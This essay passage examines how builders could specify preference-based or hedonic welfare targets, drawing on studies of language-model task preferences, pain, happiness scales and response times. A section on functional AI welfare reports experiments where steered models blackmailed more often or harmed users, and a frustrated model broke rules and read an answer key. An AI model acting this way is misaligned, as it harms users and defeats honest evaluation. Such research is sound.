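Ana's kitchen system might itself be a candidate. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models from ten providers a series of choices between two tasks. Each model had to start on the task it picked, so that its choice had a consequence. The researchers use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another.

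In one experiment, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same job, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius. Three of the jobs were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors. In another experiment, each model was given 900 pairs of questions and chose one from each pair to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers wrote 20 "leisure" questions by working backward from what models produce when they can write whatever they like. The third experiment used 720 pairs of professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy.

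The models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones of similar length, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all of them preferred the leisure questions to all others. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, such a question would lose about 86 percent of its pairings. They favored technical and scientific work over real estate. More capable models also had more consistent preferences over questions, with fewer cases of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

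Some of these results have less interesting explanations. A model may pick a leisure question because the answer is text it was already likely to produce. Other results in the study suggest that models tend to choose well-written questions, which may give an advantage to questions a language model helped to write. Several models also strongly favored either the first or the second option. When the researchers excluded the worst cases, the link between capability and consistency weakened for the Quora questions and was no longer significant for the professional tasks. The researchers had no access to versions of the models from before their final training, so they couldn't test where the preferences came from.

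Still, this is far more evidence than anyone has about Ana. Researchers can give a model the same choice thousands of times, without it remembering its previous answers, and can vary one word at a time. If Ana asks her system to sort 80 jars alphabetically and it would rather sort 40, they could measure that preference precisely and still not know whether it matters to anyone. Wang and colleagues say such preferences may support claims about AI welfare, but take no position on whether the models have experiences or moral status.

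### Does a preference need a conscious owner?

Tomasik observes that when people talk about preferences, they seem to mean the desires of an agent, especially a conscious one. Philosophers test this idea with imaginary beings. A philosophical zombie behaves and functions just like a person but has no conscious experience. David Chalmers, in *Reality+* (2022), describes Vulcans, who are conscious but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion, and who may still want to advance science or raise a family. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, adds the Blob, a sea-floor creature that has conscious sensations and thoughts but never acts and is indifferent to everything, including its own survival.

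| | Chalmers: any conscious being counts | Smithies: only beings that can feel pleasure or displeasure count | Preferences count without consciousness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulcan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blob | Yes | No | No, since it wants nothing |
| Zombie | No | No | Yes |
| Language model | If it is conscious | If it can feel pleasure or displeasure | If its dispositions amount to preferences |

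Chalmers relies on judgments about cases. He would save one conscious human from a runaway trolley rather than five zombies, but he thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work. Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for that reason, though nothing is good or bad for a rainforest from its own point of view. The judgment about the Vulcan may therefore show only that Vulcans are valuable, not that they have interests.

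Smithies then asks why consciousness should matter. If a Vulcan has interests because it pursues goals, a zombie that pursues the same goals in the same way has interests too, so consciousness is unnecessary. If consciousness alone is enough, the Blob has interests, though it is hard to say what could make its life go better or worse.

Smithies's own explanation starts from Railton's idea that what is good for someone must in some way appeal to them. Like Heathwood, he thinks a mere disposition to act isn't enough, and he uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want music or news and gets no satisfaction from it. His disposition gives him no reason to turn on a radio, and a working radio does him no good. Smithies thinks the man has no tendency to feel pleasure at the thought of what he is disposed to bring about. Vulcans and zombies lack this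 tendency too, so on Smithies's view nothing is good or bad for them.

A critic could say that the radio man's habit seems pointless because it is unconnected to anything else about him. A Vulcan who has spent 30 years on a proof, and asks us not to burn her notes, has plans, standards and a view of what is worth doing. It seems odd that her request gives us no reason to help for her own sake. Smithies answers that the added complexity makes no difference, and that anyone who relies on it must also count zombies' preferences. That is a problem for Chalmers, who wants to exclude zombies, but not for someone willing to include them. Gwen Bradford (2023) rejects the consciousness requirement because she finds no principled explanation for it. Tomasik is more inclined to care about the goals of non-conscious aliens than about those of companies. Luke Roelofs takes the middle position that a being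 counts if it has conscious states that can motivate it for reasons, and leaves open whether those states must involve pleasure.

If only conscious beings can have preferences, a preference-based target has to include a condition about consciousness. On Chalmers's view, the system has to find out whether the mouse or the language model is conscious before it gives their choices any weight. On Smithies's view, it has to find out whether they can feel pleasure or displeasure, as it would under a hedonic target. If zombies are possible, their choices can't settle either question, because a zombie would choose in the same way. The condition still requires less information than a hedonic target does, since the system needs to know only whether a being can have such feelings, not how good or bad each one is.

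If the builders reject the requirement, thermostats, companies and Ana's kitchen system are all candidates again, and the builders need another boundary. They could require a certain complexity or kind of reasoning. They could observe either in principle, but choosing the threshold would be a normative assumption.

Most builders will probably avoid the issue by having the system serve only the people who live in the house. This works well for Ana and Ben, because nobody seriously doubts that they are conscious. But it also gives the mouse no weight when Ana asks the system to order traps. The system can't justify that by the mouse's behavior, because the mouse plainly prefers to stay alive.

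## Specify a hedonic target by the same steps

At every step so far, the builders have had to supply something about Ana's preferences that her behavior doesn't show. Suppose they now aim the kitchen at how good her food feels instead. They put a dial on the table, and each minute she turns it to show how much she is enjoying her snack, from 0 for neutral to 10 for the most enjoyment she can imagine. These readings are invented.

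| | Crisps | Pear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoyment, minute by minute | 8, 7, 5, 2 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Total | 22 | 15 |
| Average of the best minute and the last | 5 | 6 |

The crisps have the higher total and the higher average per minute (5.5 against 5). But people tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its last one. If Ana does this, she will remember the pear more fondly. The builders have to decide whether to promote what she feels while she eats or what she thinks of it afterward, and more dial readings won't help them decide.

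### Choosing the longer pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, found the same split with pain. They had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. Nobody told the students that the trials would differ. When they had to pick one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one.

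The students also used a dial to report their discomfort as it happened, from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the long trial contained about the same pain as the short one, plus more. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose to repeat the long trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly. In a version without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the dial didn't cause the effect.

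Afterward, the students tended to say that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, and even that it had been less cold at its coldest. On average they knew which trial had lasted longer, but this hardly affected their choices. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students chose the trial they remembered as less unpleasant, and that this was a mistake. They doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds.

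Their verdict relies on the principle that adding painful moments to an episode can only make it worse. This is hard to deny in the case of cold water, and applying it doesn't require precise measurement, only that the last 30 seconds were worse than neutral. But the principle is about how moments combine into an episode, and no record of the moments contains it. Someone who thinks a good ending can redeem a bad evening would reject it. A hedonist can answer that relief at the end is itself a feeling, which the dial already records.

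The experiment is a bigger problem for inferring feelings from choices. Mill's test relied on the preferences of people who had experienced both options, but these students had just been through both trials, and most preferred the one with more pain. The builders would need a theory of Ana's memory to infer from her next choice how much she enjoyed her last snack.

Memory still provides some evidence. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on how people evaluate past experiences. The peak and the end together correlated at 0.58 with the later evaluation, while duration had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted the evaluation about as well as the peak and the end. If Ana's snacks all take about the same time to eat, her memory of them may be a fair guide to how they felt.

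The gap between feeling and memory matters in medicine. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, describes a trial in which doctors prolonged some patients' colonoscopies by leaving the tip of the colonoscope still for a short time at the end. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to come back for another. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong pain in this way. Armitage objects that patients can't give informed consent unless doctors tell them why the procedure is longer, and that telling them might spoil the effect.

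If the extra minutes lead to an earlier diagnosis, they may prevent more pain than they cause, and a hedonic target can count that. The case is harder when a better memory is the only benefit. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for a better memory, but that most patients who had experienced both procedures would choose the longer one. They doubt there is a straightforward answer to which preference should have authority. The builders face much the same question about Ana's evenings and her Sundays.

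### Wanting without liking

Choices can also mislead because the brain systems that make people pursue something are partly separate from those that make them enjoy it. In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that the chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the rat experiments that changed this view. Rats, apes and human infants all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can judge from a rat's face how it reacts to a taste. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in two key brain regions never ate or drank voluntarily, but when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder but did not make them lick their lips more when they got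 it.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, made rats seek out a metal rod that gave painful electric shocks. Whenever a rat came within two centimeters of the rod, a laser activated certain neurons in its amygdala. Rats in a control group soon learned to stay away and received an average of 1.75 shocks a day. The stimulated rats received about 14 a day, and they climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. When the researchers turned off the laser, the number of shocks fell by more than three quarters.

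The rats might have put up with the shocks because the laser felt good. To test this, the researchers let the rats switch on the laser without going near the rod. About 40 percent made no effort to switch it on, yet the rod attracted them nearly as strongly as it attracted the others. This counts against pleasure as the explanation, though it doesn't show what the rats felt.

Studies of people provide similar evidence. Robinson and Berridge report that dopamine-suppressing drugs reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said that both were placebos and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

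If the sight of the bag triggers an urge of this kind in Ana, she could take crisps on 80 evenings without enjoying them more than fruit. This is a problem for a target based on her choices, but it partly helps a hedonic target because it means that enjoyment has signs of its own. Builders could watch her face while she eats instead of inferring her enjoyment from what she picks.

However, a facial expression is evidence of a process that may occur without a feeling. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the process that shows in behavior, because he thinks it can occur unconsciously. In one study he cites, researchers showed thirsty people pictures of happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. People shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and people shown angry faces less, but neither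 group reported any change in mood.

Berridge also points out that nobody has scientific certainty about anyone else's feelings, and that demanding it for animals but not for adult humans is a double standard. That seems right, so builders who read Ana's enjoyment from her face are assuming a link between the expression and the feeling. Asking her to use the dial relies on a similar assumption and may also change what she feels, since Berridge cites evidence that paying attention to a pleasure can weaken it.

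### Is the step from 6 to 7 as big as the step from 2 to 3?

The totals in Ana's table make sense only if each point on the dial stands for the same amount of enjoyment. Happiness surveys often provide even less information, because they ask people only whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, show that such answers almost never determine which of two groups is happier on average.

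Suppose everyone in group A has a happiness of 5, while half of group B is at 2 and the other half at 7. Group A has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. But if the numbers show only who is happier than whom, we can replace each number x with eˣ, which keeps everyone in the same order. Group A's average is now e⁵, or about 148, and group B's is higher at (e² + e⁷)/2, or about 552.

The same trick works on realistic data. Economists usually assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that measures how spread out people are. If we replace each person's happiness x with e^(cx), where c is any positive number, the group's new average is

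e^(cμ + c²σ²/2).

As c grows, the σ² term outweighs the μ term, so the more spread-out group eventually ranks higher. If that group already ranked higher, replacing x with −e^(−cx) will rank it lower once c is large enough. The ranking is safe only if both groups have exactly the same spread, which essentially never happens.

In one of Bond and Lang's examples, 28 percent of group B are very happy and 19 percent are not too happy, compared with 20 percent each in group A. Group B looks happier, and the fitted bell curves agree, with a mean of 0.60 for B and 0.50 for A. But B's standard deviation is also larger, at 0.68 compared with 0.59. The second kind of rescaling therefore reverses the result once c is greater than

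2(0.60 − 0.50) / (0.68² − 0.59²),

which is about 1.75.

The argument holds even if everyone reports their happiness perfectly, as long as happiness either has an order but no units or has true units that nobody knows. In a companion paper, Bond and Lang reexamined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None followed from the survey answers without an assumption about how happiness is distributed.

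One reply is to compare medians instead of averages, as the economist Nattavudh Powdthavee and several colleagues have proposed. The median is the happiness of the person in the middle, and rescaling doesn't change who that is as long as it preserves the order. The median of a bell curve is also its mean, so many of the older findings still hold as claims about medians. But a median doesn't reflect how far everyone else is from the middle. If one more person in group B were at 7, its median would be 7 and it would rank above group A on every scale, however miserable the people at 2 were. A system that promoted median happiness could let the unhappiest quarter of the population become much unhappier without affecting its score.

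Other replies look at how people use scales. *The comparability of subjective scales*, a paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that there is good reason to reject assumptions that Bond and Lang rely on. The exponential scale in the example is extreme, since it makes the step from 6 to 7 about 55 times as large as the step from 2 to 3. The economist Andrew Oswald asked people to mark how tall they were on a line without numbers, and found that their marks rose roughly in proportion to their measured height. People may space their answers about feelings just as evenly, but researchers have no independent measure of happiness to check those answers against.

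The best substitute so far is what people do after giving a rating. Caspar Kaiser and Oswald reported in 2022 that people who gave lower ratings to their job, home or partner were more likely to leave, and that the chance of leaving rose by a similar amount with each point. This makes it hard to dismiss the ratings as meaningless. But concluding that the points are evenly spaced requires assuming that the chance of leaving is proportional to how bad people feel. Bond and Lang accept that tying the scale to an outcome would solve the problem in principle, but warn that the conclusions may depend on which outcome researchers pick.

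Ana and Ben may also use the dial differently, so that his 7 is her 5. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues have tried to correct for this by asking everyone to rate the same descriptions and simple pictures. If Ben gives higher numbers to all of them, he probably gives higher numbers to his feelings too, and the researchers can adjust his answers. Other researchers look for clues in how quickly people respond.

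This is largely the problem the builders had with Ben's preferences. His choices between gambles determined everything about his scale except its zero and its unit, while his dial readings determine only an order, unless the builders assume even spacing. Unlike preference, pleasure seems to have a natural zero, where an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues needed only that zero to show that the longer trial was worse.

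### A twin with her feelings reversed

Suppose scientists solve all these measurement problems. They know exactly which of Ana's brain states goes with each report she makes, and how each state affects what she does. They could still ask why one of these states feels good, rather than bad or like nothing at all.

Imagine that Ana has a twin whose brain works exactly as hers does, but whose pleasures and pains are swapped. The twin feels agony when she bites into a ripe peach, but she says it is delicious and reaches for another. She feels bliss when she burns her hand, but she screams and pulls it away. Because the two women differ only in how things feel, every test, including a brain scan, gives the same result for both. An exact formula for pleasure in terms of brain patterns, of the kind Johnson hoped for, would fit the twin as well as it fits Ana.

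William James discussed a similar possibility in 1890. He argued that if feelings had no effect on behavior, burns could feel delightful and breathing could be agony. Natural selection couldn't prevent this, because it would favor animals that avoid fire regardless of how fire feels to them. Since what is good for us actually tends to feel good, James concluded that feelings do affect behavior.

The philosophers Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett call this kind of match psychophysical harmony. Experiences tend to come with fitting behavior, such as pain with avoidance, and with accurate reports. If the laws that connect brains to experience could have been different, most alternatives would have produced creatures like Ana's twin, so the harmony looks like an extraordinary coincidence. Cutter and Crummett argue that it is evidence for God's existence.

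Some philosophers hold that pain by its very nature makes creatures avoid things. If so, the twin couldn't behave as Ana does, and behavior would be evidence of valence. Functionalists who identify pain with a state that plays a certain role say the twin is impossible because whatever plays the role of pain in her is pain. They compare imagining her to imagining water that isn't H₂O, which people can do only if they don't know what water is.

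The dispute is about whether imagining the twin shows that she is possible. People have imagined impossible things. But a chemist who knows everything about H₂O can explain why it must be wet and clear, whereas a complete account of what pain does seems to leave open whether it hurts. Functionalists can reply that nobody has a complete account yet, so we don't know whether it would leave that question open.

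The twin resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's rival reading of Ana, in which two minus signs, one on her rewards and one in her planner, cancel out. In the twin's case, one minus sign reverses the feelings and the other reverses the link between feelings and brain states. Knowing how Ana's brain works could help rule out the reversed wants, but it can't distinguish Ana from her twin, because they have identical brains. If the twin is possible, valence belongs in the bottom row of the yardstick because a fact is missing rather than a norm.

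For a kitchen system, this may hardly matter. The builders share Ana's biology and know what peaches taste like to them, so it would be very surprising if eating peaches were agony for her alone. The same reasoning is much weaker for the mouse, and gives almost no support to conclusions about a language model.

### Happiness as believing that one's wants are fulfilled

The gap disappears if pleasure is by definition something other than a feel. Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, adapts his earlier formula for preference satisfaction. That formula gave a being a the welfare

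U = Σ P(u | a) · u(h),

where h is what actually happens in the world, u(h) is how well this satisfies the utility function u, and the sum runs over every utility function the being might have. The new formula replaces what actually happens with what the being's own state indicates about it:

H = Σ P(u | a) · E[u(h) | a].

On this definition, people are happy to the extent that they believe their preferences are fulfilled. Suppose all Ana wants is for her sister's operation to succeed. Success is worth 1 to her and failure is worth 0. The operation fails, but the hospital mistakenly sends a message saying it went well. If such messages are correct 95 percent of the time, U is 0 and H is 0.95.

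A system could in principle calculate H without knowing what anything feels like. But P(u | a), the probability that Ana has each possible set of wants, still depends on the earlier formula's subjective priors and assumed rationality. The formula also requires her beliefs, which the system can't separate from her wants by looking at her choices. So this hedonic target depends on the hidden variables of a preference-based target, and it requires her beliefs even where satisfying her actual preferences would require only her wants and the facts.

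Oesterheld mentions several other faults. The formula counts every belief that someone could deduce from a person's physical state, including beliefs the person doesn't hold. Suppose Bob knows accident statistics that imply a 0.01 percent chance of his dying in a car crash in the next year. He thinks he is an unusually good driver and puts the chance at 0.0001 percent, so he is happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, though a lottery winner's joy fades. Counting only recent changes in belief would help, but the system would then have to decide which earlier being was the same person.

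Some pleasures don't seem to fit the definition. The smell of a bakery can please Ana even if she had no prior wish to smell bread. A defender might say that she wants the smell to continue as soon as she notices it, but she presumably wants that because it is pleasant. Oesterheld presents the definition as a starting point and says it probably doesn't fully capture well-being.

### Valence as what someone would choose to relive

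Another definition ranks moments by which ones a person would rather repeat. If Ana would rather repeat a minute of eating a pear than a minute of eating crisps, the pear was more pleasant by this definition. This turns valence into a preference, so the builders could learn about it by offering choices, at least hypothetical ones.

The cold-water experiment is a counterexample. Most of the students chose to repeat the longer trial, so on this definition an extra 30 seconds of pain made the experience more pleasant. A defender could limit the definition to single moments, so that people can't ignore duration, and require that they remember each moment accurately. But a memory is accurate only if it matches how the moment felt, so the definition would rely on what it was supposed to define.

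People also choose to relive moments for reasons other than pleasure. Ana might rather repeat the frightening hour before her sister woke from surgery than a pleasant hour watching television, because she was glad to be there for her sister. The builders could tell her to consider only how each hour felt, but then the question would again rely on the feeling it was meant to define. Otherwise they have to separate attraction from commitment, decide which of her choices are mistakes, and specify how well informed she should be, just as they did for her preferences. Her choices would also give them only a ranking of moments. To add up pleasures, they would need to offer her gambles between moments, and her answers would partly reflect how she feels about risk.

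### Pleasure as what pleasure does

Illusionists hold a more radical view, that experiences have no private, indescribable quality beyond what the brain does and that introspection misleads us into thinking they do. An illusionist agrees that a burn hurts but thinks the hurting consists entirely of what happens in the brain. For example, the burn seizes attention, produces an urge to pull away and leads the person to judge that something is wrong. On this view, Ana's twin is impossible because there is no further feeling to swap. Complete physical and functional knowledge would settle every factual question about valence, so valence would belong in the third row of the yardstick.

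A functionalist who believes in felt experience can reach the same row by identifying the feeling with the functional state. In both cases, someone has to decide which functions matter. Pain makes people swear, limp, complain and learn to avoid things, and a dog in pain does only some of these. The rats without dopamine got no pleasure from the sweet solution if pleasure is whatever makes an animal pursue something, but they got as much as any other rat if it is whatever makes an animal lick its lips. Neuroscientists could describe both processes completely without showing which one a hedonic target should promote. A functional definition therefore replaces a fact that might be impossible to discover with a normative assumption, much like the one about which mechanisms in Ana count as wants.

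AI researchers have begun to use functional definitions of welfare for language models. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) combines two earlier definitions. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov used "functional welfare" for a model's representation of how well things are going relative to its goals, while Ren and colleagues used it for behavior that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. Jhaveri and colleagues count such behavior and dispositions only if they vary with the model's representation of how well things are going. They take no position on whether models have moral status.

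These states can have large effects. Jhaveri and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers shifted a model's internal activity in a direction associated with desperation, and the model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario rose from 22 to 72 percent. In another study, pushing models in a "pain" direction raised the share of choices that harmed the user from 0–4 percent to 25–75 percent, while an equally strong push in a "fear" direction had no such effect.

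States that arise without this kind of intervention are weaker. In the pain study, models never took the harmful option unless the researchers altered their activity. But when Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model showed more frustration on several measures and became more likely to break rules. It also read an answer key 38 percentage points more often. Training the model on its own narrated solutions reduced the frustration.

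They propose three tests for attributing such a state to a model. Different measures of the state should agree, and the state should predict behavior outside the situation that produced it. If researchers have trained a model to change the state, the trained model should still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history. These are sensible tests of whether a state is real and has effects. Ana's twin and a zombie would both pass the first two as easily as Ana, because the tests concern what a state does.

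The definition also depends on goals. A model that fails at a task is doing badly only if completing it is one of the model's goals, so researchers have to infer those goals from its training, behavior or internal activity before they can say how well it is doing. They must also decide which human or animal dispositions indicate welfare before they can look for similar ones in a model.

A functional definition is a tempting alignment target because developers can change what it measures. Jhaveri and colleagues mention that a little further training stopped Gemma from acting frustrated when users rejected its answers. If the model's welfare consisted only of that behavior, the training improved it. But if the behavior was only a sign of something else, the training may have removed the sign without changing what it indicated, as if Ana's system had taught her to stop complaining about stale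 crisps.

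## Add evidence from the brain and from response times

So far, the builders have used what Ana chooses, what she says and how she looks while she eats. They could also time her responses and, in principle, scan her brain. Economists have already used response times to try to infer both preferences and happiness, with much the same mathematics for each.

### How long Ana hesitates

People decide faster when the options differ more. They identify the brighter of two lights sooner if the difference is large, and choose sooner between lotteries or foods if they like one much better. Psychologists call this the chronometric effect. Oddly, this means people spend longest on the choices that matter least to them, presumably because the brain needs more time to tell close values apart.

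*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this effect to infer preferences from inconsistent choices. The choices alone are not enough if tastes vary from evening to evening in an unknown way. Suppose Ana values crisps 1 unit more than fruit on each of the 80 evenings she chooses crisps, and fruit 5 units more than crisps on each of the 20 evenings she chooses fruit. Although she chooses crisps four times as often, she values fruit more on average, by 0.2 units an evening. The softmax rule excludes this possibility only by assuming that her tastes vary symmetrically.

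Response times can rule it out without that assumption. If Ana much preferred fruit on those 20 evenings, she should have chosen it almost at once. The table gives two invented records, each with 80 evenings of crisps and 20 of fruit.

| Time limit | Evenings she had taken crisps | Evenings she had taken fruit, if she is slow to pick it | Evenings she had taken fruit, if she is quick to pick it |
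| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 seconds | 40 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 seconds | 80 | 20 | 20 |

If she is slow to pick fruit, crisps lead at every time limit, so crisps must be worth more to her on average. If she is quick to pick fruit, fruit leads after one second, and the question stays open. In general, let p be the share of evenings on which she takes crisps, and let F(t) be the share of her choices of a snack that she makes within time t. Her record reveals a preference for crisps if

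(1 − p) · F_fruit(t) ≤ p · F_crisps(t) for every t.

We don't need to know how many seconds correspond to a given gap in value, but we must assume that a gap of the same size takes equally long to act on whichever snack has the higher value. This assumption fails if, for example, the fruit is on a higher shelf and so takes longer to reach.

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that slightly more than 60 percent of the inconsistent choices in one snack experiment meet this condition. Researchers also used the experiment to test whether response times help predict choices outside the data. If Ana takes crisps over rice crackers quickly and olives over rice crackers slowly, she probably prefers crisps to olives. They ranked 17 snacks for each of 31 people using only choices between each snack and one reference snack, then predicted how those people would choose between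 the others. About 80 percent of the predictions were right, compared with 74 percent for a conventional softmax model. When a person preferred both snacks to the reference snack, or the reference snack to both, only the times could rank them, and accuracy was about 65 percent. It approached 100 percent for the pairs with the largest differences in timing.

The method also helps separate random slips from stable patterns. Benkert and colleagues cite work that applied the timing condition to people who choose a guaranteed prize over a risky one but switch when the chances of winning both shrink in proportion. That work found that these reversals reflect preferences rather than noise, though a stable pattern can also be a mistake that a person makes every time.

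For the same reason, the builders can't tell from response times whether Ana takes crisps out of habit. A habitual choice is quick, and the method treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. They also can't use response times to rule out that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and chooses perversely. Her hesitation depends on how much more she wants one snack than the other, not on which one she wants more, so reversing both her wants and her planner leaves every response time unchanged.

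### Choices that depend on the default

Response times may be more useful for people like Joe, who takes whatever is at the front of the cafeteria counter. Benkert and colleagues consider two ways of presenting a choice, each of which pushes people toward a different default. They assume that both push an indifferent person equally hard, and that this person accepts either default equally fast. Anyone who accepts a default faster than the indifferent person really prefers it. The method finds the cutoff time at which the share of people who really prefer one option and the share who really prefer the other add up to 100%.

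They tested this on an experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would get a Covid vaccine. The form preselected "yes" for one group, "no" for another and nothing for a third. The vaccine was declined by 30.3 percent of the first group and 34.2 percent of the second. From those two groups alone, the method predicted that 33.8 percent would decline when nothing was preselected, and 33.5 percent did. Averaging the two groups would have given 32.3 percent.

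The prediction was very close, but the defaults changed people's choices by only about four percentage points, so any estimate between the results under the different defaults would have been close. When the researchers repeatedly redrew samples from the data, the timing method came closest of three methods 55 percent of the time. The test also assumes that the answers on the neutral form show what people really want. That is reasonable for a form with two boxes, but a cafeteria may have no neutral layout, because some food has to be at the front.

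### How quickly people say they are happy

Bond and Lang objected that survey answers like "happy" and "unhappy" hide how happy or unhappy people are within each category. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, recover some of that information from response times. People answer faster the further their happiness is from the threshold between the two answers. So if, at every time limit, a larger share of rich people than of poor people have answered "happy" and a smaller share have answered "unhappy", then for any level of happiness, a larger share of the rich than of the poor is above it. Stretching the scale can't reverse this result, because it depends only on the order of the levels.

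Liu and Netzer questioned about 8,000 people online to check that the chronometric effect occurs in surveys. Anyone who answered "rather happy" then had to choose between "very happy" and "moderately happy". Those who chose "very happy" had answered the first question faster on average. The same pattern appeared in all 28 comparisons, which also covered topics such as trust and politics, and was significant at the 1 percent level in 25 of them. Because some people answer every question quickly, the researchers compared each response time with how long the person took to give their marital status.

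They could rank groups by average satisfaction with work and social life in every comparison, but by overall happiness in only some. When the survey offered three answers, they couldn't rank any groups. A person whose happiness rises within the middle category moves away from one threshold and toward the other, so the response time doesn't show where in the category they are. To use response times this way, Ana's system would do better with two buttons marked "pleasant" and "unpleasant" than with her dial.

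Benkert and colleagues used 3,743 of the answers to test whether additional income brings less happiness to people who already have more. The data were consistent with this hypothesis and clearly contradicted the opposite one, that additional income brings them more happiness. This gives some support to Robbins's opponents, but the test assumes that rich and poor people mean the same thing by "happy", which Robbins would not have accepted.

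A theorem by Benkert and colleagues covers both uses of response times. Its hidden variable can be the gap in value between two snacks or the distance between a person's happiness and the threshold for saying "happy". The snack rankings are easier to test because researchers can compare them with later choices, while Liu and Netzer had to rely on a further report. But a later choice confirms only a prediction about choices, as with the taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Response times also can't distinguish Ana from a twin with swapped feelings, who would press both buttons exactly as fast as she does.

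### Patients who cannot move or speak

Some people give no response that can be timed. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports on 241 adults with brain injuries who did not respond to spoken commands at the bedside. Researchers at six centers gave them instructions, such as imagining playing tennis, and recorded their brain activity with a scanner, scalp electrodes, or both. Sixty of them (25 percent) showed activity indicating that they were following the instructions. A little over half of those 60 had shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, so doctors had not thought all of them were unconscious.

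A patient who fails the test may still be aware. Of 112 patients who visibly responded to commands, only 43 showed the expected brain activity, probably because the tasks require several minutes of concentration. The scanner and electrode results matched hardly more often than expected by chance, and the share of unresponsive patients who passed ranged from 2 percent at one center to 45 percent at another. In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026) describes a woman who failed a similar test and, after recovering, reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

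Researchers have used the same technique to ask patients questions. The patient imagines playing tennis for "yes" and walking through their house for "no". According to Nautilus' *The Ethics of Consciousness Hunting*, a patient named Scott Routley correctly confirmed his name and the year, and identified a care worker he had first met after his injury. His other answers indicated that he had no pain and liked watching hockey on television.

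Weijer, Peterson and colleagues (2014), in *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury*, distinguish two kinds of question that doctors might ask such a patient, such as whether the patient is in pain and whether the patient permits them to give a narcotic for it. Doctors at the bedside can't observe either the pain or what the patient wants, and the scanner gives them the same access to both. In each case, the patient has to understand the question, consult a state that nobody else can see, and imagine whatever signals the answer. Correct answers about names and dates give doctors as much reason to trust the patient's answer about pain as the answer about treatment.

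In practice, doctors may be able to act on the answer about pain sooner. *Empowering the voiceless. Disorders of consciousness, neuroimaging and supported decision-making* notes that asking about pain is already possible and could greatly improve a patient's care, but that using brain scans to obtain informed consent meets considerable skepticism. Hawkins explains that this is because a patient who can only answer yes or no and tires quickly can hardly discuss the risks of a treatment and its alternatives. Weijer and colleagues think doctors could in principle test a patient's capacity to decide, but perhaps not for decisions about ending life.

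Consent requires more than a preference. A patient can want the television off without understanding any medicine. But an idealized preference also requires information and reflection, so builders who want to correct for ignorance in a patient's preferences would face much the same obstacle as a doctor who needs consent.

Preferences have an advantage when a patient can't answer at all, because relatives may remember what the patient used to want, whereas earlier conversations can't show whether the patient is in pain now. Weijer and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs of pain, such as a raised heart rate or brain activity like that of healthy people in pain. They also hope to show that the brain structures needed for pain and pleasure are among those needed for awareness, so that evidence of awareness would be evidence of both. Hawkins reports no consensus on which structures are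 sufficient for pain. Some researchers think pain requires the cortex, the brain's outer layer, while others point to deeper structures. Because a test can miss a conscious patient, Hawkins recommends presuming that patients are conscious and strongly considering pain relief for all of them.

A patient's past wishes may also be a poor guide to how their life is going now. People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but can move little except their eyes. Weijer and colleagues cite a study in which most of these patients said they were happy, though healthy people tend to imagine the condition as terrible. Someone who once asked never to be kept alive in that condition may have been wrong about what it would be like.

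### When the parts have no labels

Scans of this kind show only a little of what a brain is doing. Suppose instead that the builders had a complete diagram of Ana's brain, with every part and every connection. Stuart Armstrong, whose theorem with Mindermann showed that any wants fit any behavior, distinguishes three levels of access to an agent:

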